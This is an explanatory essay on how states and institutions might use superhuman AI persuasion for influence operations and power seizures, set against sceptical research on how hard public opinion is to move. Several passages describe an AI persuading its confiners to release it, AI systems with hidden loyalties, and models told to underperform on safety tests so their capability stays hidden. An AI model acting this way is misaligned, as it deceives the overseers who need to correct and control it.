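# How states and institutions could use superintelligence to manipulate public opinion, and what this means for rivalry between states

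## What it means to manipulate public opinion with advanced AI

Public opinion is the distribution of views in a population on subjects such as wars, elections and foreign countries. Governments have tried to influence it, at home and abroad, through print, then broadcasting, then social media. In the 1980s the Soviet Union spread the claim that the United States had created HIV in a laboratory. Such campaigns needed many writers, translators, agents and cooperative editors. AI can now do much of their work. In *The Emerging Risk of Virtual Societal Warfare*, a 2019 RAND Corporation study for the US Defense Department, Mazarr, Bauer and colleagues warned that AI and personalised messaging could let an aggressor change "people's fundamental social reality".

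### Persuasion, manipulation and influence operations

Most AI researchers use "persuasion" to mean any deliberate attempt to change what someone believes or does by influencing their thinking. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, add that the target must in principle be able to resist, which excludes threats and force. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which openly offers reasons and evidence, and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Deception, or planting a false belief, is one form of manipulation. Some writers, including Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) in *Online Influence Campaigns*, use "persuasion" only for the honest kind, so "AI is persuasive" can mean different things in different papers.

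A government can persuade without manipulating. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) mentions the American practice of declassifying intelligence documents to undermine Russia's war on Ukraine. The United States released the material as its own, and foreign audiences could weigh it or ignore it.

The International Burke Institute's website described an "expert community" based in Israel and published an index of national sovereignty that flattered Russia. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), people very likely in Russia used ChatGPT to promote the institute while hiding their location. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the site, 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. Much of the copied scholarship was genuine, but the manipulation lay in who presented it and why.

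The line between the two is sometimes blurry. Jones and Bergen give the selective use of facts as an example, and the declassified documents could be criticized for this, since American officials chose which ones to release.

An influence operation is an organised effort, often covert, to shift the opinion or behaviour of a chosen audience. Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, apply the term to any such effort that is covert or deceptive, whether the message is true or false and whoever is behind it. This broad definition is useful because it includes a government that targets its own voters. Mazarr and colleagues' term, "hostile social manipulation", excludes that case because it covers only attempts to do harm in a target country. An operation need not convince anyone. It may aim to rouse people who already agree or to crowd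 out an awkward story with a louder one.

### How far AI has come

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Nobody had built it by December 2026. AI systems already surpass experts at some tasks, and several forecasters think the rest may follow soon. In the Defense One article *‘I was seriously wrong’*, Croxton (2026) describes experts who think superintelligence may arrive as early as 2027.

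In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. They also expect that in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows progress, a company will probably have AI researchers good enough to replace the best human ones. Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluation group METR that the AI company Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping with the research. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model gave under a 4 per cent chance of so large an AI-driven speed-up. The forecast changed this much because of one report, so it could change again. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026),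 in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, gives somewhat less than even odds that AI will replace human researchers in 2027 and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline.

None of these milestones is about persuasion. A system better than top experts at virtually all tasks would presumably also argue better than professional campaigners, but persuasion could be one of the exceptions that "virtually" allows, and whether people change their minds depends on them as well as on the speaker. Superhuman persuasion, the ability to change minds better than the most skilled humans, is for now only inferred from weaker systems.

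### Who runs operations, and at whom

Foreign ministries, intelligence services and militaries mostly try to influence opinion abroad. Musulan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Bradshaw and others, also list communication ministries, police forces, state-funded media, political parties, private contractors and sympathetic citizens' groups among those that try to shape public opinion. The best-equipped governments keep large permanent teams that do their own research and run campaigns at home and abroad, while the least equipped act only at home and around particular events such as elections.

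Some firms manipulate public opinion for hire. Musulan and colleagues report about $60 million in contracts between 2009 and 2020, which is probably an undercount. Hiring a firm puts some distance between a government and the work. It can also get around AI companies' rules on who may use their models because, as Goldstein and colleagues point out, a marketing agency has plenty of legitimate reasons to hold an account.

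AI companies sell the tools, ban some of the people who misuse them, and shape what their own chatbots tell the public. Much of what outsiders know about AI in covert campaigns comes from these companies' reports, which overrepresent operators careless enough to use a product that its maker monitors. The companies can't monitor someone who downloads an open model and runs it privately. Burtell and Woodside expect persuasive power to shift towards whoever has AI expertise, money, personal data and few legal limits. They add that banning companies from some persuasive tools could shift that power towards states and criminals.

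The obvious target is a rival's public, because a state might want to weaken its support for a war or an alliance. The publics of third countries are also targets, because states compete to look better than their rivals there. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), from the US radio station KJZZ, describes how Russian operators whom OpenAI banned in 2026 tried to undermine support for Ukraine among Latin American audiences.

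Governments may most often target their own citizens. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by an American research and advocacy group, describes leaders manipulating online narratives in the worst autocracies and in some of the world's freest societies. Freedom House reports that, of the survey's 21 indicators, the one for manipulation of online sources has worsened most consistently over 15 years. Tech Policy Press' *Global internet freedom declines for 15th consecutive year* gives the survey's estimate that 70 per cent of the world's population live in countries whose governments sought to manipulate online content, whether or not they succeeded.

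### The steps of an operation

An operator starts by studying what people already believe, whom they listen to, and which of them might change their minds. This used to take analysts who knew the language and the local quarrels. Musulan and colleagues describe how operators can now sort social media users into types from their posts, profiles and habits. A language model can read this kind of unstructured material directly. Jones and Bergen note that a chatbot can also ask people questions and store the answers, and that a model can imitate different groups of voters so that an operator can test a slogan on them first. The test helps only if the simulated voters resemble the real ones.

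People resist arguments that run against their settled attitudes, so operators tend to choose messages that appeal to an existing grievance. A China-linked campaign that OpenAI exposed in 2026, for instance, played on American worries about data centres and energy prices. A model can fit a different argument to each reader, whereas a human planner has to guess which grievance suits a whole segment of the public. How much more persuasive this tailoring makes a message is disputed.

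The saving from using AI is easiest to calculate for production, and Goldstein and colleagues offer a simple formula. Suppose an operator pays staff *w* an hour and a writer produces *H* posts an hour, so each human-written post costs *w*/*H*. If a language model writes the posts instead, staff only review them. A reviewer checks *R* posts an hour, and a share *p* of them is good enough to use. Each usable post then costs (*c* + *w*/*R*)/*p*, where *c* is the cost of generating one post. When *c* is close to zero, the model is cheaper as long as *R*/*H* is greater than 1/*p*. For example, if one post in five is usable, the model is cheaper when a reviewer can check more than about five posts in the time it takes to write one.

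If a writer earns $20 an hour and produces ten posts in that time, each post costs $2. A reviewer on the same wage can check 100 machine-written posts an hour, so each usable post costs $1 if one in five is usable. If nearly all are usable, as is likely with stronger models, the cost falls to about 20 cents. These figures cover only the cost of producing posts, which may not persuade anyone.

Machine-written text also lacks some of the clues that used to give campaigns away. Human operators misused idioms or pasted identical text across dozens of accounts, and fake journalists created by Russian military intelligence were exposed when they plagiarised one another. A model writes fluently in the local language and words each post differently.

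Getting text to readers is harder to automate than writing it. One employee can run only so many believable accounts, and platforms look for accounts that behave alike. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) note in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that one per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the content in Russia's 2016 Twitter operation. They expect these limits to ease with AI swarms, which they define as sets of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared goal while varying what they write. The agents adapt as people respond, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. A high volume of posts is not enough to make a swarm, and *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Africa, also excludes ordinary botnets and human-led campaigns that only use AI to write.

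Swarms of this kind are largely a projection, and older methods still matter. According to KJZZ, OpenAI found that campaigns that placed false stories in established news outlets seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

Operators have always struggled to measure the public's response. They count clicks and shares, which are poor evidence of belief. Goldstein and colleagues cite, as an example of traceable impact, a 2005 study in which 27 per cent of African Americans still believed the claim about HIV. But a survey cannot show how many of those people got the idea from Moscow. Staff also have reasons to exaggerate. The Russian operatives of 2026 had ChatGPT write reports to their superiors, and some of those reports credited the operatives with events they had not caused.

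AI can read thousands of replies at once, and people in a conversation often say whether they have changed their mind. But an operator lacks a comparison group of people who never saw the message. Automated tests that show different versions to different users could supply a comparison for clicks and replies, but not for votes, which the operator cannot see.

Last, the operator adjusts the campaign. Human teams have long tried a message on one platform before spreading it to others. Schroeder and colleagues imagine swarms running millions of small tests and copying the winners at machine speed. Developers can also reward a model in training each time it shifts a reader's view. Jones and Bergen compare this with Go, where researchers trained programs that play better than they do, and suggest that a model might find arguments that work for reasons its operators cannot follow. This is one plausible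 route to superhuman persuasion, but it depends on what the operator measures. A system trained on clicks will get better at getting people to click, which may not mean changing their views. The most advanced swarms envisaged in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* would also revise their own intermediate goals, so their operator would give up some control over the message.

### Three channels

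The most familiar channel is online content such as comments, articles, images and videos. It persuades by argument and also by volume, since people take cues from what others seem to think. *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), from the radio station KIOS, describes a China-linked operation that used ChatGPT to write posts and then the replies to them. Operators risk exposure because posts are public, so platforms, researchers and rival governments can find them.

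In conversation, an AI talks with one person at length, either posing as a human or openly as a companion or assistant. This combines several steps of the operation, because the operator can use a single question from the chatbot both to learn about the target and to check whether the last argument worked. Jones and Bergen note that such a system can hold an argument back until it has learned enough to present it well. Burtell and Woodside put more weight on trust. Sessions with Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft first developed, averaged 23 conversational turns by an in-house count, compared with nine in text messaging between humans. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual partner that asks a user what they thought of a televised debate, then steers the conversation, which nobody else would see, towards doubts about one candidate.

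The third channel is the ordinary answers of chatbots that people already trust. People come to the chatbot themselves, usually with a question and not expecting a pitch, so the operator doesn't have to find a way to reach them. The operator can influence them through what an answer includes, what it leaves out and which sources it relies on. The company that trains the chatbot has the most direct control over its answers, and a government may pressure the company. Jones and Bergen worry that advertisers could pay for slanted answers.

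Outsiders can try as well, by publishing large amounts of text for AI systems to learn from or retrieve, which researchers call LLM grooming. Schroeder and colleagues cite the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of web domains that few humans visit, apparently so that programs collecting text for AI will pick them up. Text planted this way can reach people through a chatbot's answers even if no one reads the original posts.

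A chatbot can also give slanted answers without anyone intending it. Burtell and Woodside cite the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google never meant it to persuade him of this. Someone who sees only a chatbot's answer cannot tell whether somebody manipulated the chatbot or it made a mistake.

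## The view that superhuman persuasion would decide contests for power

Some AI researchers and company leaders think that whoever controls AI much more persuasive than any human could use it to take or keep power, or to dominate other countries. They count persuasion, along with weapons design and hacking, among the abilities that could decide such a contest. Soldiers, civil servants and voters act on what they believe, so someone who could reliably change their beliefs would have less need to fight them.

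The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this ability "social manipulation" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He listed it among six "superpowers", abilities that would make an AI strategically dangerous if it greatly outdid humans at them. An AI with this superpower could recruit human supporters, persuade the people confining it to let it out, or talk a government into a course of action. Bostrom was mostly concerned with an AI pursuing its own goals, but a government that controlled such an AI could use the same ability, and later writers worry about both cases.

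*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicting that AI will be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". If he is right, governments will have to deal with superhuman persuasion before they have superintelligence to help them.

Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluation group METR, proposes a definition of "highly competent persuasion" in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which draws heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman. A person talks to an AI for as long as they like, knowing beforehand that it is an AI, that it may lie and that it can produce fake but realistic videos. The AI meets the definition if there is about an even chance that the person will trust it more than other sources of information for the next few days.

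She also describes two weaker versions. After some months, a companion bot would influence its user's opinions about as much as a charismatic, opinionated partner does. An assistant bot would be so reliable on everyday matters that its user would also trust it on questions they cannot check and let it filter their news.

Barnes gave a 15 per cent chance that the strong version would become technically possible, with about $100 million of dedicated effort, at least a year before AI that can plan strategically over long periods. She gave the companion and the assistant 30 per cent each. The timing condition lowers these figures, and she included it because she would worry about an AI strategist first if one already existed. She called the numbers "very made-up" and thought the danger from persuasion was perhaps a tenth as large as the danger from AI with harmful goals of its own.

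Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, goes much further in *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay. He points out that some people already treat chatbots as girlfriends or develop delusions while talking to them. He thinks much stronger models that had known a person for months or years would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". A ruler could use them to keep people loyal under repression that would otherwise make them revolt. Amodei shares the common worry about Chinese propaganda on TikTok, but thinks a personal AI agent that shaped all of someone's opinions would be far more powerful.

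His examples support only part of this. They show that conversation with today's AI can affect some people deeply, but nobody chose the delusions in advance. Barnes wrote in 2021 that brain damage and drugs can make people certain of very strange things, but that it seems much harder to make somebody certain of one particular thing. She thought trust might be an exception, because cults seem to change whom their members trust. If so, an AI could first try to become the source a person turns to, and try to change their opinions later.

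### How it would work

Amodei describes an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working perhaps 10 to 100 times faster than a human. A campaign with that much labour could give each citizen a personal persuader, which would learn what that person fears, whom they admire and which arguments they have already rejected.

Surveillance would make this easier. Amodei expects powerful AI to be able to read and make sense of the world's electronic communications, gauge public sentiment from billions of conversations, and detect disloyalty as it forms. A government that could read its citizens' private conversations would learn much more than today's influence operators can about which messages worked and on whom.

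The model would also need practice at persuading people. Barnes estimated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats with an AI, each followed by a question about their opinions. A developer could then train the model on the answers. Barnes noted that what people say just after a conversation may not be what they believe or will act on. Follow-up surveys would help, and learning to influence people's opinions several days later would still be much easier than learning to pursue plans in the world over years.

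Persuasion is also easier over repeated conversations. Barnes argues that an AI doesn't have to convince people for good in one sitting, as long as they trust it and come back before the effect wears off. The assistant bot could earn that trust by giving correct answers about trains, recipes and tax forms, which users can check. They would then believe what it told them about a foreign war, even though they couldn't check it. An operator could keep the assistant honest for years, then change its answers on one subject when that subject mattered.

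Alex Kastner, a contributor to the AI Futures Project, puts more weight on coordination. He imagines a superintelligence that nudges people all over the internet, with each nudge tailored to the recipient's emotional triggers. It would have information on what each person wants and knows, and could coordinate its influence on them. A minister who heard the same doubt about an ally from an adviser, a journalist and a party donor in one week would probably take it as three independent opinions, even if one system had prompted all of them.

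Finally, an AI workforce would replace people who might refuse orders or leak information. Amodei notes that autocracies depend on humans to carry out their orders, and that there are often limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. Propaganda staff can also defect and reveal what they did. AI systems would not necessarily be more obedient, though, because developers can train them to refuse. A ruler would need a model without such limits or enough control over a developer to remove them.

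### Why a moderate advantage might be enough

Some people who hold this view think an AI would need to be only slightly more persuasive than humans to win power. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, an online essay about an AI that wants power for itself, argues that because Lenin, Hitler and Bonaparte won control of states with human abilities, a somewhat more capable AI should be able to do the same. It would not have to appear in public. It could find ambitious people, help many of them at once, and then put more effort into those who got ahead.

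If each such proxy has a 1 per cent chance of reaching high office, and the chances are independent, someone who backs 100 of them has a 63 per cent chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). In practice the chances would not be independent. Some proxies would compete for the same post, investigators who exposed one might find the others, and in a calm and well-run country nearly all of them might fail together.

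In the essay's view, an AI that couldn't win power by persuasion in calm times could wait for a crisis, just as Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance. The wait might be short, because AI could itself cause a crisis, for example through mass unemployment. Someone with a persuasive AI could also try to destabilize a stable society, which is what much of Lenin's advice was about, according to the essay.

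A third possibility is to persuade a few leaders rather than the public. According to the essay, the heads of AI companies are the most obvious targets, because they expect AI to turn out well, they are biased towards things they helped to make, and their companies have chatbots with almost a billion users and models that write code for much of the world. A state could likewise target a rival's president or general staff. Amodei mentions influence operations against the people who run nuclear weapons as one way powerful AI might undermine nuclear deterrence.

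In Kastner's own scenario, the chief executive of an AI company gradually gains political power with the help of a superintelligence. He thinks an AI only as good as the best human politicians might well be enough, if it was extremely well informed about everyone involved and could influence them all in a coordinated way. The executive would start with money and prestige, and could take credit for benefits that AI brings. This is easier to believe than the brainwashing Amodei describes, because politicians already win power this way. It is also a weaker claim, since the AI improves the odds of someone who already had a chance.

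The historical examples are weaker evidence than they seem. We remember Lenin because he succeeded, and the essay concedes that most people with such ambitions fail. It argues that successful dictators were unusually deliberate, and that Lenin and Hitler wrote about their plans years beforehand. But this shows only that ambition helps. Showing that skill decides the outcome would require evidence that the would-be dictators who failed were less skilful, and the essay doesn't compare the two groups.

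### Seizing power from inside

The people best placed to use such an AI may already be in a government or an AI company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, describes how a small group, or even one person, could use AI that surpasses top experts to take over a state, including an established democracy. Coups have always required the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but AI could replace these people with systems that obey one leader. AI systems could also have hidden loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for somebody else.

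This view depends largely on a few people having abilities that nobody else has. Forethought argues that if everyone had the same AI, different groups could keep each other in check. But training costs are rising, and a developer whose AI speeds up its own research could leave competitors behind. Inside that developer, most employees might never get full access to the models that are best at persuasion, planning and hacking. The chief executive could demand full access for the sake of productivity, and a head of state could demand it for national security. They might also hide how capable the AI was by telling it to do badly in safety tests.

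With that access, the group could combine the tools. AI advisers could plan a gradual weakening of courts and elections, look for gaps in the constitution and write propaganda that makes each step look reasonable. A head of state could ask them how to get the army to adopt AI that obeys the president. Hacking could give the group control of existing military robots. If the group's opponents relied on AI secretly loyal to the group, that AI could give them bad advice at a critical moment. This last method would manipulate people through a source they trust, and it would need to mislead only a few dozen of them.

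Persuasion matters less in a coup than the label "superpower" suggests. In a fictional story from Forethought, the head of a US government AI project puts hidden loyalties into the army's AI systems and then surrounds the White House with robots, and public opinion plays no part. Kastner, by contrast, replaced the military coup in an early draft of his scenario with a slow political rise, because an AI able to defeat the army could probably manage something less heavy-handed. Even so, the fewer human soldiers and officials a leader needs, the fewer people the leader has to persuade. Persuasion would therefore matter most in the years before AI replaces those people, and afterwards perhaps as a way to make a seizure of power look legitimate.

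Forethought recommends rules against misuse, audits for hidden loyalties, and having developers share powerful AI with several independent groups. Sharing would prevent any one group from having exclusive access, but the companies that supply the AI could still gain power. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) argues that when both sides of a contest have the best systems, neither gains an edge, but both depend on whoever builds and controls the AI. The paper adds that persuasive AI could also counter the concentration of power and have good effects under the right conditions. Amodei, whose company is one of these suppliers, agrees that AI companies are a danger, since they could use their products to brainwash their users. He considers them less dangerous than governments because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

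### Would societies notice and adapt?

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* came out of an argument with a friend who thought that there is "mostly an efficient market for power", in which people have already taken the easy opportunities and anyone who tries a new trick meets resistance. A hacker can exploit a flaw in a computer system that was working perfectly a minute earlier, but people notice strange events, talk about them and push back. They learned to distrust advertisements and spam, and might learn to distrust persuasive machines.

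The essay replies that this market has often failed, since revolutions are common and some dictators kept power until they died. This is true, but other states eventually defeated Hitler and Bonaparte. Pushback from abroad can therefore work, though in both cases it took years of war.

Amodei gives two better replies. First, people resist only when they see that something is wrong, and he thinks a takeover by surveillance and propaganda alone might never give them a clear moment to see it. Second, he expects that people could defend themselves against AI propaganda only with the help of comparably powerful AI. Their defense would then depend on having such AI, and he fears that the leader in AI could keep pulling ahead. Even if several governments had equally powerful AI, each could use it to control its own population, which would have no such AI.

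Barnes thought that AI companions and assistants would take several years to spread and change society, which would give people time to respond. She suggested that people could verify that they are talking to a human, use AI to filter out manipulative content, and ban or label manipulative systems. A sudden jump in persuasive ability would leave less time for these responses, although a persuader would still have to reach people before it could influence them.

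Adaptation can also go badly. Barnes expected that people who feared manipulation by someone else's AI would try to limit themselves and their children to sources that shared their ideology. This would protect them from outsiders but make them more dependent on whoever ran those sources. In the worst case, she foresaw isolated groups unable to cooperate, or a stable authoritarian state. An autocrat could present such isolation as a defence against foreign AI, and many citizens might welcome it.

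### Has evolution already perfected persuasion?

Humans have been trying to persuade each other for as long as they have had language, and those who were good at it or hard to fool probably had more children. Barnes concluded that we should not expect many easy ways to manipulate people. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* made a similar point by comparing persuasion with mathematics, which mattered little for survival. Humans are probably far from the limit in mathematics and may be much nearer to it in persuasion, so the commenter guessed that superhuman mathematics would come long before superhuman persuasion, which is nearly the reverse of Altman's prediction. The commenter was unsure, because language models already seemed fairly persuasive and further training might improve them.

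Barnes replies that evolution mainly protects us in short encounters with people we have no reason to trust. Friends and partners influence us a great deal, but each has time to be close to only a few people, and no campaign can afford to give every voter a friend. AI could supply that time cheaply. On this view, the AI need not persuade better than a human. A system with roughly the influence of an opinionated spouse over each of a hundred million users, controlled from one place, would be unprecedented even if no single conversation were remarkable.

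Experiments with text conversations suggest another gap in the evolutionary defence. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* attributes the AI's advantage to its speed and the large amount of information it delivers in each conversation. Our ancestors had reason to watch for liars and flatterers, but they never met anyone who could make dozens of relevant factual claims in a few minutes on any subject. The paper considers it possible that people can't tell which of those claims are false. If so, the accuracy of their resulting beliefs will depend mostly on the people who build and run the AI.

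Another commenter doubted that better arguments would be enough. Charles Manson controlled his followers with drugs and power games, and the same words have a different effect when a large, frightening man says them than when an AI does. But AI can add faces and voices, and it can recruit a charismatic human to speak for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about superintelligence, raised a possibility that is harder to rule out. In a talk quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he said that we don't understand exactly how the brain works, which makes it a good place to look for weaknesses. Since nobody has found such a weakness, this remains a guess. The CIA's MKUltra programme looked for something like it and had little success, though Barnes's impression is that it was not especially well run.

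### How AI experts rate the danger

The writers above are a small group, and most of them work on AI risk. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The survey ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

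The list of 24 risks included "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", defined as the use of AI for purposes such as propaganda, censorship and malicious surveillance to manipulate politics, opinion and behaviour. Each expert could pick the three risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. This one came third, chosen by 22.1 per cent of experts, after weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent) and the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent). If the experts had spread their choices evenly, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5 per cent.

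The disinformation and influence category ranked lower when the experts rated severity, and was not among the five most severe risks. "False information" was, but that category covers AI that misleads people by accident. The experts rated severity only for risks in their own fields, and 96 of them claimed expertise in disinformation and influence. Each spread 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On the scale published by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, the worst level for democracy is global democratic collapse or "authoritarian lock-in".

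The researchers also asked the experts how much practical, cost-effective countermeasures would help. With these in place, the experts gave only five of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. Disinformation and influence was not among the five, but no risk fell below 5 per cent, so its estimate was between 5 and 10 per cent. The category covers surveillance as well as propaganda, so these answers do not show what the experts think of persuasion alone.

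The survey also did not ask what would happen if AI became a superhuman persuader. The closest category is "dangerous capabilities", which includes persuasion and political strategy along with deception, weapons development and hacking. It tied for the highest average severity, and the experts gave it a 21.5 per cent chance of causing catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as they were. Saeri and colleagues warn that their experts may be more worried than other people in the field, since some nominated themselves. They add that domain experts often give higher odds of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do.

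Opinions varied widely in the written comments. One participant wrote that whoever controlled AI companions could sway the emotions of much of a country, and that programmers, chief executives and ministers were as easy to manipulate as anyone else. Another thought AI was overwhelmingly likely to undermine elections, but expected transparency rules and limits on access to do much to prevent it.

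## The view that public opinion is too hard to move for AI to be decisive

Most of those who doubt that persuasive AI could decide contests for power are psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers. They can draw on decades of studies, most of which found that propaganda, advertising and news have small effects on people. They accept that AI can write convincing messages cheaply, but they don't think a shortage of such messages ever kept propagandists from controlling the public.

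### People check what others tell them

The French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much less gullible than many thinkers since ancient Greece have supposed. In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017), like Barnes, expects evolution to have given humans an ability to screen what they hear, which he calls epistemic vigilance. People compare a message with what they already believe, ask whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and weigh the reasons given. They reject whatever doesn't fit their views unless they have some other reason to accept it, according to a passage from his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* quoted in Freethink's *Hugo Mercier says we've been misinformed about misinformation*. He concludes that religious leaders, politicians and advertisers all find mass persuasion very difficult, according to an interview page from 80,000 Hours, a careers charity.

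Later evidence mostly supports his view. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025), a review of fears about AI and elections, cites a pooled analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. On average, participants were good at telling false news from true, and they were more prone to doubt true stories than to believe false ones. Fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs, but they hardly affect how people feel about a candidate or intend to vote.

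But vigilance is supposed to let some messages through. In Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, Mercier points out that apes are much harder to influence than humans, and suggests that our ancestors became more open to influence as they got better at judging whom to listen to. Simon and Altay explain that people believed the news of Queen Elizabeth II's death almost at once because they trust journalists on such matters and the journalists all agreed.

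This leaves room for advanced AI to change opinions. The reliable assistant that Barnes imagined would pass Mercier's test of competence, and a system with superhuman reasoning could offer very good arguments. Simon and Altay themselves expect chatbots to gain more trust as they become more accurate, though they think people will still compare chatbots' answers with sources they find reliable. In a 2024 survey they cite, only 27 per cent of people trusted generative AI for political news and information, and 7 per cent used it for this.

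People's vigilance would therefore probably hinder a superintelligence less than it hinders today's propagandists. But even a superintelligence might struggle to convince people that the shops were full when they had just seen empty shelves.

Barnes thought an AI companion might influence its user as much as an opinionated partner does. The sceptics Simon and Altay looked at research on couples and found little sign that people change their politics to match their partner's. People mostly choose partners who already agree with them, and couples who do grow more alike may do so because they now share an income, a house or children. On this view, if a spouse can't change someone's politics, a chatbot is unlikely to.

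One reply is that these couples are weak evidence about the influence of a partner who disagrees and is trying to persuade. Few people spend their marriage trying to change their spouse's politics, and those who would have disagreed most never married each other. An operator could also leave the user's party loyalty alone and try to shape their views on a subject they have never thought about.

### Campaigns rarely change votes

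Elections offer some of the best evidence on mass persuasion, because campaigns spend heavily on it and researchers can run experiments on real voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) pooled 40 earlier experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements in American elections. Contact in the last two months before a general election raised support for the campaign's candidate by an average of 0.13 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.29 to 0.55). The best guess is that a campaign wins over about one in 800 of the voters it contacts, or about one in 175 on the most optimistic reading of the evidence.

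The earlier experiments provided little evidence on face-to-face contact, which many researchers expected to work best. So Kalla and Broockman ran nine studies in 2015 and 2016 with Working America, an organisation that sends canvassers door to door. In the randomised experiments, Working America first enrolled voters in online surveys on dozens of subjects, so that they wouldn't connect the questions with the later visit. Canvassers then visited the voters and gave each one, at random, either a case for a candidate built around the issue that mattered most to that voter or a placebo message on another subject. Follow-up surveys compared the two groups. Within two months of the 2016 election, the average effect was −0.005 standard deviations, or about a quarter of a percentage point against the candidate, which is far too small to distinguish from zero.

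Incompetent canvassing can't explain this result, because the same organisation raised support for its candidate by about 11 points in a 2015 Democratic primary for mayor of Philadelphia. In August 2016 it also raised support for the Democrat running for the Senate in Ohio, but the gain had disappeared by election day.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that, close to a general election, voters know which party each candidate belongs to and have already heard the main arguments from both sides. A campaign can tell them little that is new, and what it tells them rarely outweighs their party loyalty. Campaigns do change votes in primaries, where the candidates all belong to the same party, and on ballot measures, which carry no party label. The average effect on ballot measures is 3.2 points. More advertising doesn't seem to help in general elections. Simon and Altay describe a later experiment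 in which about 1.7 million persuadable voters each saw an average of 754 political advertisements over eight months, with minimal effect.

These results come from campaigns that humans designed, and Kalla and Broockman allow that someone could still develop more persuasive messages. Those who expect more from AI reply that a conversation differs from an advertisement, because the AI can answer a person's objections. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI does this better than skilled, well-motivated people. But canvassing is also a conversation, and it failed near a general election. An AI would need some further advantage, such as knowing more, talking for longer or coming back every day. It would also need people to talk to it. Simon and Altay point out that researchers pay their participants to talk to a chatbot, which a campaign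 could hardly do for a whole electorate.

Better AI would probably help more with choosing whom to talk to. Working America ran early experiments to find out which kinds of voters responded, then sent its canvassers to similar voters. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls and intuition, according to a summary for campaigners by Kalla and Broockman (2017). They caution that the method found persuadable voters only in some elections and takes considerable money and skill, and that the gains might be a statistical fluke. If the gains are real, AI that can run and analyse thousands of small experiments would let many more operators use the method.

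How easily opinion moves also depends on the subject. A state that wants to weaken its rival's alliances doesn't need to swing a general election. Many voters with a firm party loyalty have no settled opinion on a sanctions package or a distant territorial dispute, so persuasion on these questions may work more as it does on ballot measures than in presidential races. Kalla and Broockman's estimate of zero is good evidence that AI would struggle to swing a polarised general election, even if it argued far better than any canvasser, because party loyalty doesn't depend on the canvasser's skill. It is much weaker evidence about foreign policy, at least until the parties take sides and voters follow them.

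### Lies were already cheap

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argues that the amount of false content AI can produce, a common source of alarm, hardly matters because demand limits how much misinformation people consume. More supply would raise consumption only if false stories were scarce or people wanted ones they couldn't find, and neither is true. The internet is full of free misinformation that nobody reads. The average user sees very little misinformation, and a small group of very active users, often strong partisans or people who distrust institutions, accounts for most of the consumption. Russia's 2016 Twitter operation had a similarly narrow audience. People everywhere can easily find conspiracy theories online, but the theories are more popular in more corrupt countries, which suggests that people's experience creates the demand.

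The other limit is people's attention. A false story has no effect unless someone sees it, and AI doesn't give people more time to read or watch things. Simon, Altay and Mercier also note that AI lowers the cost of writing a targeted message but not the cost of delivering it.

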